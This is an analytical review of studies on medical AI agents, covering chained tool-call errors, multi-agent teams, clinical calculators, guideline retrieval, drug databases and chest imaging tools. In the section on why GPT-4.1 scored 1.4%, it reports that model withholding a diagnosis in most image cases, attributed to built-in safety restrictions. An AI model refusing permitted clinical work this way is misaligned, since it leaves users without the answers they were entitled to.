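### The arithmetic of chained errors

If each call succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* calls all succeed is *p*ⁿ. Ferber and colleagues' cases required 3.2 calls on average. At GPT-4's success rate of 87.5% per call, three calls would all succeed about 67% of the time (0.875³). To complete three calls 95% of the time, an agent would need a success rate of about 98.3% on each.

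Ferber and colleagues saw some sign of this effect when they varied the age, sex and origin of their patients to create 300 versions of the cases. Performance depended mainly on how many tools a case required.

Real calls are rarely independent, because some cases are harder than others. If GPT-4 succeeded on 98% of calls in four-fifths of the cases but only 45.5% in the rest, its average would still be 87.5%, but its chance of getting all three calls in a case right would be 0.8 × 0.98³ + 0.2 × 0.455³, or about 77%. More cases are completed without error when the errors are concentrated in the hard ones. In the actual study of 20 cases, eight missed calls would leave 12 cases complete if each occurred in a different patient, but 18 if they all occurred in two patients.

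An early mistake can also cause later ones, because it stays in the context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that something like this occurred in roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures on three general agent benchmarks, although deciding which steps are wrong is partly subjective. This dependence makes flawed runs worse, but it does not reduce the chance of a perfect run, which contains no first mistake.

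Later steps can also repair earlier ones. If an agent fixes a fraction *r* of its failed steps in time, the success rate per step rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. There are no good estimates of *r* for medical agents, and two studies of other tasks give very different values. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and office software, and reports that the agents repaired 725 of them (52%), often within a few steps. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, repaired only 19% of its wrong steps in conversations that required tools.

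| Calls in the chain | No repair | 19% repaired | 52% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 73% | 83% |
| 5 | 51% | 59% | 73% |
| 10 | 26% | 34% | 54% |

These figures are only illustrative, because they apply the borrowed repair rates to GPT-4's 87.5% and assume independent steps. Under these assumptions, an agent that repairs half its errors would still fail almost half of its ten-step tasks.

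To repair an error, the model needs some sign that it has occurred and has to act on that sign. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of general-purpose multi-agent systems. The first error typically came about 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the final failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents recover, but it suggests that they could have avoided many of these failures with information they already had.

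In medicine, some errors in a chain of tool calls are easier to notice than others. A call with a missing input usually produces an error message, and the model can try again. A conflict between a reported mutation and a prediction from the tissue image is also visible, as it was for patient X. But if MedSAM outlines the wrong structure on the second scan, the calculator will still divide the two areas correctly. The guideline search will then return genuine advice on progressive disease, and the agent may cite it accurately for a patient whose tumour has not grown.

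## What additional agents and reasoning steps add and cost

A second agent can review the case to catch mistakes that the first one misses. About 82% of the 49 medical agent studies that Vatsal and colleagues graded used several agents. Some systems create a team of specialist agents that discuss the case until they agree. Others add a critic that reviews the diagnosis, or divide the work between a planner, an executor that carries out the steps and a verifier that checks the result.

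Most systems create their specialists by instructing a general language model to act as, say, a cardiologist (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, *AI Consilium*, 2026). Few use separate medical models. Each added role takes more computing and time, and the same computing could instead let one agent reason longer or try the case several times.

### MDAgents and its teams

*MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that chooses a team to suit the question. A moderator, a language model acting as a general practitioner, first rates the question's complexity. A single agent answers simple questions. For moderately complex questions, a recruiter picks specialist agents, who exchange messages in rounds until they agree, and the moderator gives them feedback when they don't. For the most complex questions, a series of teams write reports, and a final agent reads them all and decides.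 The three routes took 14.7, 95.5 and 226 seconds on average.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on 50 questions from each of ten medical datasets, mostly with GPT-4 as the underlying model. The system scored highest on seven of them. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it reached 88.7%. The best single-agent method, a majority vote over several answers, reached 83.9%, a difference of only two or three questions out of 50.

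Larger teams were not reliably more accurate. On text-only questions, accuracy was 64.2% when a single agent answered them all, 71.6% when a discussing team did, and 65.8% when they all took the slowest route. Accuracy was highest, at 81.2%, when the moderator chose the route for each question.

Retrieval of medical documents and a moderator's review helped more clearly. Across all ten collections, retrieval alone raised average accuracy from 71.8% to 75.2%, the moderator's review alone raised it to 77.6%, and both together raised it to 80.3%. Kim and colleagues report the combined gain of 8.5 percentage points as 11.8%, which is the relative increase. Unlike retrieval, the moderator's review added no outside text, so its gain is some evidence that a second look can help by itself, although the review also used extra computing.

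### MAI-DxO and the restricted physicians

Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses one language model to play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and one checks the panel's work for consistency. After debating, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

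*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system sees two or three sentences about the patient and has to request everything else. A second language model has the case file and answers these requests, making up plausible results for tests the published case does not mention. A third model grades the diagnosis. The program also adds up the cost of the tests at American prices, plus $300 per visit.

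| Who diagnosed | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| 21 physicians, on the 56 newest cases | 19.9% | $2,963 |

The panel raised accuracy from o3's 78.6% to 81.9%, but this gain was not statistically significant. A version that runs several panels independently and then selects the best diagnosis reached 85.5%. That gain over o3 was significant, but some of it may come from making more attempts. Weaker models gained more from the panel.

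The savings on tests are more impressive. One patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 suspected antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering anything and got it right for $795. But o3 alone had instructions to be sure to ask enough questions and order enough tests, with no mention of cost. Telling it to watch the price might have achieved some of the saving without a panel. Computing came to only about $0.15 per case.

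Nori and colleagues describe MAI-DxO as four times as accurate as physicians. The physicians were all generalists, 17 from primary care and four from hospitals. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, partly because the published cases are online. In practice, a generalist with a case like this would look things up and probably refer the patient to a specialist. The comparison therefore shows how hard the cases are for an unaided generalist, but it is weak evidence about ordinary care. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the test also could not show how often MAI-DxO raises false alarms.

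### Manus and OpenManus

*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) measured both the benefits of agent systems and the computing they require. It tested Manus, a commercial agent with a planner, an executor and a verifier, and OpenManus, an open-source counterpart run on Llama-4. Both can browse the web, run code and edit files.

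One of the tests was AgentClinic, in which the model under test plays a doctor. Other language models play the patient and report test results, and the doctor has at most 20 turns to reach a diagnosis. Liu and colleagues used 214 cases based on exam questions (AgentClinic-MedQA), 200 based on hospital records (AgentClinic-MIMIC) and 120 with medical images. They also wrote two modified versions of OpenManus, one with instructions to act as a physician's assistant and one that was further encouraged to use tools when uncertain. The results on the exam-based cases were:

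| System | Correct | Tokens per case | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 alone | 51.4% | 14,576 | 32.2 |
| OpenManus, unmodified | 48.1% | 92,954 | 39.0 |
| OpenManus as physician's assistant | 56.5% | 142,316 | 54.6 |
| The same, encouraged to use tools | 60.3% | 168,957 | 68.9 |

The difference between 60.3% and 51.4% was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, it amounts to 19 more correct diagnoses, with about 1.7 million extra tokens used for each. The unmodified agent did slightly worse than Llama-4 alone, so any benefit came from the task-specific instructions rather than from the agent itself.

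On the cases from hospital records, the best version of OpenManus scored 28.0%, again not significantly better than Llama-4 alone. The article gives Llama-4's score as 24.0% in the text but 21.0% in the table. The table is almost certainly right, because its confidence interval, 15.9% to 27.2%, matches 42 correct answers out of 200, or 21.0%, and the discussion mentions a gain of 7.0 points, which is 28.0 minus 21.0. The unmodified OpenManus also scored 24.0%, so the figure in the text may be a copying error.

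OpenManus did score significantly higher than Llama-4 alone (30.3% against 23.2%) on MedAgentsBench, a collection of 862 multiple-choice questions that fewer than half of a panel of language models had answered correctly. But it used 29,150 tokens per question, about a hundred times as many as Llama-4. GPT-4.1 alone scored 28.8% with 274 tokens per question, and its score was not significantly different from that of OpenManus. Switching from Llama-4 to GPT-4.1 would therefore have given most of the same improvement with almost no extra tokens.

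Manus scored only 16.1% on these questions. Manus is a closed system, so Liu and colleagues could not tell whether its plans were bad or its verifier let errors through. On the image cases, a version of OpenManus with an added medical-vision tool did about as well as Llama-4 alone.

Newer models have superseded all the models in this study, so its accuracy figures are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

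### Why GPT-4.1 scored 1.4%

On the exam-based AgentClinic cases, GPT-4.1 scored 1.4%, or three cases out of 214, probably because it kept the conversation going until its turns ran out. A lack of medical knowledge cannot explain the score, since GPT-4.1 beat Llama-4 on MedAgentsBench, and the older GPT-4 scored 51.6% on exam-based cases in *AgentClinic*, the paper that introduced the simulation. On the image cases, GPT-4.1 gave no diagnosis in 93% to 94% of runs, which Liu and colleagues attribute to built-in safety restrictions. MedGemma gave no diagnosis in any AgentClinic case.

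A score like this mostly measures whether a model gives a final answer in the format the simulation expects. It can also make agents look better than they are, because a harness that gets the model to give a final answer will raise the score without improving the model's medical ability. In this study, an extra Llama-4 step put OpenManus's replies into the required format. It would help if studies reported unanswered cases separately and asked every model for its best guess on the last turn.

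The extra step also filtered out invented facts. Before filtering, the unmodified OpenManus made up a patient's answer or a test result 3.4 times per exam-based case on average, and the tool-encouraged version did so 2.2 times. The article's abstract reports that safeguards removed 89.9% of hallucinations, but this figure compares the hallucinations left in the improved version with all those the original version produced. Within the improved version, the filter blocked 814 of 986 hallucinations, or about 83%. Oddly, accuracy was not significantly lower in cases where an invented fact got past the filter.

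### A critic that saw too little

Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, tested a critic with a newer and much stronger agent. The agent diagnosed 551 patients from hospital records by questioning a simulated patient and requesting test results. In one set-up, it could also consult the critic, MedGemma, before submitting its diagnosis. Accuracy was 87.1% with the critic and 88.4% without it. The difference is about seven patients, too few to conclude that the critic did harm, but there is no sign that it helped overall, although pneumonia was a partial exception.

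This result is unsurprising because the critic received the agent's list of possible diagnoses but not the conversation or the test results. It could suggest a disease the agent had overlooked, but not notice that the agent had misread a blood test. The agent could also choose not to consult it. A critic with access to the full record might do better, so the experiment is weak evidence against critics in general. Zhang and colleagues dropped the critic for the rest of their study and used repeated runs of the single agent to identify doubtful cases.

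### One agent against several at equal cost

Many studies that favour teams of agents compare them with a single answer from a single model. *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* describes one in which four doctor agents and a supervisor agent discussed 302 rare-disease cases. The team found the most likely diagnosis in 34.11% of cases, against 19.65% for GPT-4 alone, but it also used much more computation. Baydili and colleagues argue that teams should be compared with the strongest simpler workflow that can do the task.

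One such workflow is to ask the same model several times and take the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies, mostly of general reasoning, and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer and the study also reported a repeated-sampling baseline. In 53 of them, the team did no better than repeated sampling. In one of the nine studies, averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, a single run scored 67.0%, a debate among five agents scored 71.5%, and a vote over five answers scored 74.7%. The debate had started from five such answers, so discussing them gave a worse result than taking the most common one.

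*PACE* includes a small model of how this can happen. Suppose that in each round of debate, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability *a*, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability *b*. If a share *p* of agents is right before the round, the expected share afterwards is

p + (1 − p)a − pb,

which is lower than *p* whenever p > a/(a + b). With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, the threshold is 75%. A group that starts at 60% rises to 66%, but one that starts at 85% falls to 81%. The model assumes that agents switch at the same rates however many others agree with them, which is unrealistic, but it does suggest why debate might help weak models and hurt strong ones.

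Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with several kinds of multi-agent team on non-medical questions that required several facts about the world, giving each system the same total number of tokens for reasoning. They report that the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, where no system could reason usefully.

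They also give a theoretical reason. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can read, and *M* the messages that a team passes along. The team writes *M* from *C*, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. In medical terms, if one agent summarises a long record and leaves out the potassium result, the next agent cannot recover it from the summary. The argument assumes that the single agent makes good use of everything in front of it, which real models often fail to do with long or cluttered inputs.

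Recent medical studies are more favourable to teams, but they did not compare them with alternatives using equal computing. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) compared three team designs with a single answer, using four models and three clinical tasks. The teams scored higher in 23 of 36 comparisons, but their explanations were not generally more reliable. The rate of false or unsupported claims clearly fell in four comparisons, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and clearly rose in eight, all with the other three models. Going from three agents to seven made little difference.

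For 190 difficult published cases, Bokov and colleagues had models write opinions in several specialist roles and then combine them. A language model that the team had calibrated against physicians' ratings scored the combined reports higher than the main specialist's first opinion on all five criteria that applied to both. Here too, the combined reports used many more model calls, and Bokov and colleagues warn that such gains do not show that the discussion was responsible.

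### When an extra step is worth it

Tran and Kiela's argument also implies that dividing work among several agents can help when a single agent has too much to keep track of, even though the messages between agents lose information. Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, where coordinated agents maintained their accuracy under heavy clinical workloads better than a single agent did.

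Teams whose members gather different evidence also look promising. *STAGE-Med* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that limits most of its agents to different parts of a list of permitted actions, while one agent may use the whole list. The system outperformed both MIRA, which has a single agent, and a team without these limits. Since both teams had several agents, the division of the search probably mattered more than the number of agents. But giving agents different evidence doesn't guarantee good results, because they also have to pass on what they know and use what they hear. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave debating agents different pieces of the evidence for a four-choice question, they scored below chance.

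The evidence so far favours adding a step only if it brings in information or a check that the model lacked. Retrieval or a calculator can do this. Another copy of the model reading the same text mostly provides one more attempt, and a vote can usually combine several attempts with less computation. If MedSAM outlines the wrong structure, for example, a critic can catch the mistake only by comparing the outline with the scan, not by rereading the final recommendation.

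## Calculators, guidelines and databases as tools

A doctor can check the result of a calculator, document search or database query more easily than a reading of an X-ray, by redoing the calculation or opening the source. Many of the remaining errors occur when the agent picks the wrong tool or misreads the inputs.

### A pneumonia score step by step

CURB-65 estimates the risk of death for an adult who caught pneumonia outside hospital. It gives one point for each of five findings. Suppose a 72-year-old woman arrives with pneumonia, and her notes contain the following:

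| Item | One point if | In her notes | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | Newly disoriented | Nurse writes that she keeps asking where she is | 1 |
| Urea | Above 7 mmol/L | Blood urea nitrogen 20 mg/dL, equal to 7.1 mmol/L | 1 |
| Respiratory rate | 30 or more a minute | 24 | 0 |
| Blood pressure | Upper value below 90, or lower value 60 or less | 118/74 | 0 |
| Age | 65 or over | 72 | 1 |

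Her score is 3, which doctors usually treat as severe pneumonia that needs hospital care. Reading the inputs correctly is harder than adding up the points. An agent that overlooks the nurse's note gets 2, an intermediate risk. If it also enters the converted urea value, 7.1, into a calculator that expects mg/dL, it gets 1, a score at which many patients can go home. But if the woman has dementia and is no more confused than usual, the correct score is 2.

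The agent can also choose the wrong score. CURB-65 does not suit patients who developed pneumonia in hospital or whose breathlessness comes from a clot in the lung, but the calculator will still return a number for them.

Goodell, Chu and colleagues tested task-specific calculators in *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (2025). According to Ahn, the calculators cut wrong answers from 88% to 16% for a Llama-based agent and from 64% to 4.8% for a GPT-based one. They also did better than retrieval or code execution alone, probably because a model that can run code may still misremember the formula, while one that looks up the formula may still make a mistake in the arithmetic.

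### Misread notes and wrong calculators

The standard test of these skills is *MedCalc-Bench* (2024), in which a model must compute one of 55 scores or values from a patient note. Most numerical answers count as right if they are within 5% of the reference. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) divided the work between two models. GPT-5.5 wrote each calculator once, as a short program, and Qwen3-8B, a small model trained for the purpose, read the inputs from each note. The system got 86.7% of 1,100 cases right. Of its 146 failures, 80 involved misread inputs and 66 came from the calculators.

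One misread input affected the HEART score, which estimates risk in patients with chest pain. The note listed atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, but no diagnosis of high cholesterol. The model recorded high cholesterol as absent, so the score came out as 4 instead of the expected 5. The expected answer is debatable because the patient also had diabetes, and doctors often prescribe such drugs to patients with diabetes whatever their cholesterol level.

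A faulty calculator can do more damage than a misread note because it can repeat the same error for many patients. GPT-5.5's program for converting steroid doses searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone" and found the shorter word inside the longer one, so it used the wrong conversion for every hydrocortisone dose. In one case it returned 4.89 mg of dexamethasone instead of about 6 mg. Zhong and colleagues had tested each program on eight random examples, but the tests did not catch the error.

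In these tests the question names the score. *MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also includes questions that give only a clinical goal, such as assessing a patient's risks of stroke and bleeding before treatment with blood thinners. The best agent's F1 for choosing calculators was 99.6% when the question named one, but fell to 60.0% when the agent had to work out which ones a case required. Part of this drop may come from the answer key, which for most of these cases lists only the scores that an earlier benchmark had asked about for the same patient. An agent that picks another suitable score therefore loses marks.

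### AgentMD's library of calculators

Thousands of risk scores exist only in research papers. *AgentMD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn them into working calculators. A search of PubMed, an index of medical papers, returned 339,952 articles. GPT-3.5 picked out 33,033 that seemed to describe a new risk score, and GPT-4 drafted 24,190 calculators from their abstracts. GPT-4 then checked the drafts against six criteria, such as whether the inputs matched those in the abstract, and kept the 2,164 that met all six.

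Three people examined 100 of these calculators, half of them the most cited and half chosen at random. On average, they found the computing logic correct in 87.6% and the interpretation of the result correct in 89.0%. If the same rate held for the whole library, about 270 calculators would have faulty or incomplete logic, even after GPT-4's own check. The agent's results matched hand calculations in 91.6% of 500 tests with inputs written by GPT-4, but in only 84.0% of 100 tests that people had written to include borderline values.

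On RiskQA, a set of 350 multiple-choice questions, AgentMD with GPT-4 scored 87.7%, while GPT-4 alone scored 40.9%. But Jin and colleagues built the questions from calculators in AgentMD's own library that had passed the manual check. AgentMD therefore always had the right calculator available, in a correct version, while GPT-4 alone had to rely on recall of scores that can be obscure. AgentMD picked the intended calculator for 82.3% of the questions, so at least 19 of its correct answers came from a different calculator or a guess.

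AgentMD did less well on real notes. It applied 16 common, physician-selected calculators to 698 notes from an emergency department. For each calculator, two physicians reviewed the five patients whom the agent ranked at highest risk. Where the patient was at least partly eligible for the calculator, they judged 52.3% of the calculations correct and another 28.5% partly correct. AgentMD did worst on the HEART score and a rule for neck injuries, because it made wrong assumptions about missing values. Reviewing only the top-ranked patients probably over-represents cases in which an error inflated the risk, and it cannot show which high-risk patients the agent missed.

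Jin and colleagues also tested whether the calculators helped predict deaths in hospital. They report that 113 calculators did better than GPT-4's own estimates, but they had screened 604, so GPT-4 did at least as well as the other 491.

### Do current models still need calculators?

Without tools, language models still do poorly on these calculations. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, report that a wide range of models averaged 43.9% on MedCalc-Bench. Much of the difficulty is remembering the formula. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, added the formula or scoring rules to each question. The table combines these results with those of Zhong and colleagues, who also quote a score for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Python, which lets it write its own calculations. All the scores are for a corrected version of the benchmark.

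| Model | Help it received | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | None intended | 51.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | Formula in the question | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | None | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to read inputs | Calculators written by GPT-5.5 | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Python | 86.2% |

GLM-4.6V could run Python in both conditions and may sometimes have used it, so its score of 51.9% may be higher than it would have been without any tools.

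Krohn-Grimberghe then gave 198 remaining failures to GPT-5.2, which could also search and run code, and it solved 140. The study did not test whether GPT-5.2 could also solve every case that GLM-4.6V had solved. If it could, it would reach about 95%.

A strong current model seems to need a way to run code and should look up the exact rules, but it may not need a ready-made calculator. When GPT-5.5 wrote the calculators without looking anything up or correcting them against examples, they gave the right answer in 74.5% of cases, even with perfect inputs. With both steps, the figure rose to 94.9%. Ready-made calculators remain valuable for small models that a hospital can run itself, and people can test the calculators before using them on a patient.

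Scores on the original benchmark understate what models can do, because many of its reference answers are wrong. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, estimate that at least 27% of the test answers are wrong or impossible to compute from the note. They found that these errors lowered the measured accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points. GPT-4 had extracted the clinical details behind the reference answers, so later models lost marks when they disagreed with its extractions.

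Krohn-Grimberghe also found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators. One program misspelled "liver disease", so patients with the condition got no points for it. One of the listed corrections looks wrong, however, because it raises the CURB-65 threshold for blood urea nitrogen from above 19 to above 20 mg/dL. The original limit of 7 mmol/L equals 19.6 mg/dL, so the woman in the example, with a value of 20, should get a point but would lose it under the correction.

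### How retrieval works

Many medical questions cannot be answered with a formula, so the agent has to find the answer in a guideline or a drug label. Before anyone asks a question, a program splits these documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.

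When a doctor asks a question, the same model converts it into a vector *q*. The program compares *q* with the vector *p* of each passage, often by their cosine similarity,

sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|),

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The program places the highest-scoring passages in the language model's input, each with a label, and the model writes an answer that cites the labels.

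Every step can go wrong. Splitting a document may separate the instruction "halve the dose" from its heading, "severe kidney disease". Embeddings tend to capture the topic of a passage better than its exact claim, so a passage that permits a drug in pregnancy may rank next to one that forbids it. A search for the ten closest passages returns ten even if the collection doesn't contain the answer. Finally, the model may cite the wrong label.

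Unlike basic retrieval, agentic retrieval lets the model search again. This helps if the first search used the wrong words, but not if the documents are out of date.

### Tests in radiology and myeloma

In *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of retrieval on 104 multiple-choice radiology questions. Their system assigned each answer option to a separate research module, which searched the reference site Radiopaedia and refined its queries. GPT-4o-mini helped turn the findings into a report, which the model under test read before answering.

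Across 25 models, average accuracy was 67% without retrieval, 69% with a single search and 75% with the agentic system. Small and mid-sized models gained most; Qwen 2.5-7B, for example, rose from 55% to 71%. Models with more than 200 billion parameters gained less than two points on average, although one of them, DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion), rose from 76% to 86%.

A radiologist judged the retrieved text relevant for 48 of the 104 questions, under a rule that allowed no incorrect or off-topic content. On those questions, average accuracy rose from 68% to 81%. The overall averages imply that it also rose on the other 56, from about 66% to 70%. Some of the text retrieved for those 56 may still have been useful, or the models may have benefited from reading another model's analysis.

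Treatment recommendations are harder to grade. Zhai, Bar and colleagues (2025), in *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, tested five systems on 50 scenarios about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. One system was HopeAI, an agent that gathers and combines clinical trial results. Three specialists rated the answers without knowing which system had written them.

| System | Accurate | Contains invented information | Usable without editing |
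|---|---|---|---|
| HopeAI (agent) | 82.0% | 5.3% | 25.3% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 64.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Myelo (basic retrieval) | 58.7% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.0% | 10.0% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.0% | 8.0% | 4.0% |

The authors' affiliations include HopeAI, Inc., the company behind the winning system, and Bristol Myers Squibb, which sells myeloma drugs. In 64% of the scenarios, the specialists disagreed on whether HopeAI's answer was usable, so the 25.3% depends heavily on who rated the answers.

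The article is also unclear about how the other systems ran. It states that all answers date from June 2024 but gives o1-preview's release date as September 12, 2024. It describes the general-purpose models as relying only on internal knowledge in one place but mentions their access to live search in another. Myelo was a weak comparison because its makers designed it partly to support patients and caregivers. The study provides some evidence that an agent can write better treatment advice than the general models of 2024, but it cannot show how much of the difference came from retrieval.

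### Citations that support the claim

A citation can point to a real document and still be useless. A program can check whether the document exists by looking up its identifier, but checking whether the cited passage supports the claim requires reading both. A doctor also has to judge whether the passage applies to the patient. For example, a trial in newly diagnosed myeloma may be of little use for a patient whose disease has returned after three treatments.

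About a quarter of the citations from Ferber and colleagues' oncology agent were unsupported, and such errors can go unnoticed when the answers are correct. In the radiology study, the retrieved text failed the relevance test for about half of the correct answers (an average of 37.4% of all answers). A study that graded only the final answers would have counted these as retrieval successes.

### Agents that query many databases

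Some questions need facts from several databases, and searching for similar passages is a clumsy way to find a specific drug's maximum dose. TxAgent (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has 211 tools for looking up drugs, diseases and their biology. Many of them return one section of a US drug label, such as its dosage or contraindications. Because descriptions of all 211 tools would take up too much of the model's input, a separate retrieval model finds the ones that fit each step.

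In one example, a patient taking Prozac for depression was considering adding Xolremdi, a drug for a rare immune disorder. The agent needed two lookups to advise against the combination. The first showed that patients should not take Xolremdi with drugs that depend on the enzyme CYP2D6 to clear them from the body, and the second, on Prozac's interactions, showed that CYP2D6 breaks down Prozac.

TxAgent is built on Llama-3.1-8B, which Gao and colleagues trained on 85,340 worked examples of reasoning and tool calls. On 3,168 questions about drugs, with the answer options hidden, TxAgent scored 92.1% and GPT-4o 66.3%. On 456 questions about choosing a treatment for a particular patient, TxAgent scored 75.0%, DeepSeek-R1 67.5% and GPT-4o about 61%.

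Much of this advantage comes from access to the labels. The questions concern drugs approved in 2024, which the other models had probably seen little of in training, and those models had no tools. When GPT-4o replaced the tools and answered TxAgent's queries from memory, TxAgent's score on the multiple-choice version of the drug questions fell from 93.8% to 72.7%. But a model also has to be able to use the tools. Two other models of the same size, both trained to call tools, had access to all 211 and failed to give a valid answer to more than half of the drug questions.

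Gao and colleagues call the 456 treatment questions real-world scenarios, but language models generated them from drug labels, and each has exactly one suitable drug. A doctor often has to choose among several permitted drugs, and labels rarely show which works best. The results of a label search can also depend on wording. In another example, TxAgent searched for blood pressure drugs whose labels warn against use in patients with "AV block", a fault in the heart's electrical signalling. Some beta-blocker labels use "heart block" instead, so an exact search for "AV block" might miss them.

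DeepRare applies a similar design to rare diseases. Its developers, Zhao, Wu and colleagues, described it in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (2025). A central language model coordinates agents that use more than 40 tools to convert the patient's symptoms into standard terms, search the literature and similar cases, and analyse genetic data. The system then ranks possible diagnoses and links each to the supporting evidence.

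Given only standard symptom terms, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 57.2% of cases on average across eight datasets, 23.8 percentage points more than the next best method. In 109 cases that also had genetic data, it reached 70.6%, compared with 53.2% for Exomiser, an established program for ranking gene variants. Specialists agreed with 95.4% of the chains of reasoning they reviewed. The first diagnosis is still often wrong, so a doctor would have to work through the list, but links to the evidence should make that quicker.

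## Agents that read medical images

Many orchestrators can process images directly, but radiology agents still get much of their information from specialist programs that convert the image into words or numbers. Each conversion loses some information, and how much that matters depends on the kind of image and how well the orchestrator interprets images.

### From image to text

Chest X-ray agents tend to use the same few kinds of tool. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *EATS*, set out what such tools take in and return:

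| Tool | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | X-ray | A score for each of 18 conditions |
| Segmentation | X-ray and a list of organs | A mask marking the pixels of each organ |
| Locating a finding ("grounding") | X-ray and a phrase | Coordinates of a box |
| Visual question answering | Question, usually with the X-ray | A free-text answer |
| Report drafting | X-ray | Findings and a summary |

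A mask is an image, so another program has to measure it before the orchestrator can report the result in words. *RadAgents* (2026) describes a chest X-ray agent and includes a procedure for measuring heart size. A program finds the row where the heart mask is widest and divides that width by the width of the chest on the same row. If the heart spans 620 pixels and the chest 1,100, the ratio is 0.56, which is above the usual limit of 0.5, so the agent would report an enlarged heart.

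But that limit is for films taken with the beam entering through the patient's back. Staff usually X-ray bedridden patients from the front, which makes the heart look bigger. If the orchestrator receives 0.56 without the direction of the beam, it may report a normal heart as enlarged. A classifier output such as "pleural effusion, 95%" leaves out even more, including which side the fluid is on and how much there is.

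Report-drafting tools can also leave out abnormalities that they have, in effect, detected. Lee, Janizek and Hong (2026) measured this loss in *Closing the Perception–Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions*. They trained a model to write reports on chest CT scans, and a separate program to predict 18 findings from the model's internal representation of each scan. The predictions had a macro-F1 of 0.603, compared with 0.393 for the written reports. For one scan, the predictions included lung nodules and calcified arteries, but the report described a normal examination.

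Part of the problem was that the reports mentioned too few findings. When Lee and colleagues limited the predictions to the same number of positive findings as the reports, the predictions' score fell to 0.476. They then trained a model to answer yes or no for each finding before writing the report, with a heavier penalty for missed findings. Its reports scored 0.628, matching the predictions made from its own image data.

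### MedRAX

*MedRAX* (Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues, 2025) connects GPT-4o to tools of all five kinds, plus one that generates artificial X-rays. The agent follows the ReAct loop until it can answer, needs to ask the user something or runs out of time. It stores each tool's output so that it does not have to run the tool again.

In one example, the user asks the agent to show the main disease on an X-ray. The classifier returns 95% for pleural effusion and 86% for atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung. The agent picks the effusion, sends the phrase "pleural effusion" to the grounding tool and displays the resulting box. When the user asks for an outline of the more affected lung, the agent uses the box to identify it as the right lung and calls the segmentation tool. Choosing the effusion as the main disease is debatable, because a classifier's score reflects how likely a condition is, and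 the most likely condition may not be the most important.

To test the agent, Fallahpour and colleagues built ChestAgentBench, a set of 2,500 six-choice questions based on 675 cases from Eurorad, a public radiology collection. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the case descriptions, and the team removed those with missing information or unsupported answers. They also used three tasks from CheXbench, an existing benchmark. In the fine-grained task, the model must tell similar findings apart, and random guessing would score about 50%.

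| Test | Questions | GPT-4o alone | CheXagent | MedRAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestAgentBench | 2,500 | 56.4% | 39.5% | 63.1% |
| CheXbench, Rad-Restruct questions | 115 | 53.9% | 57.1% | 68.7% |
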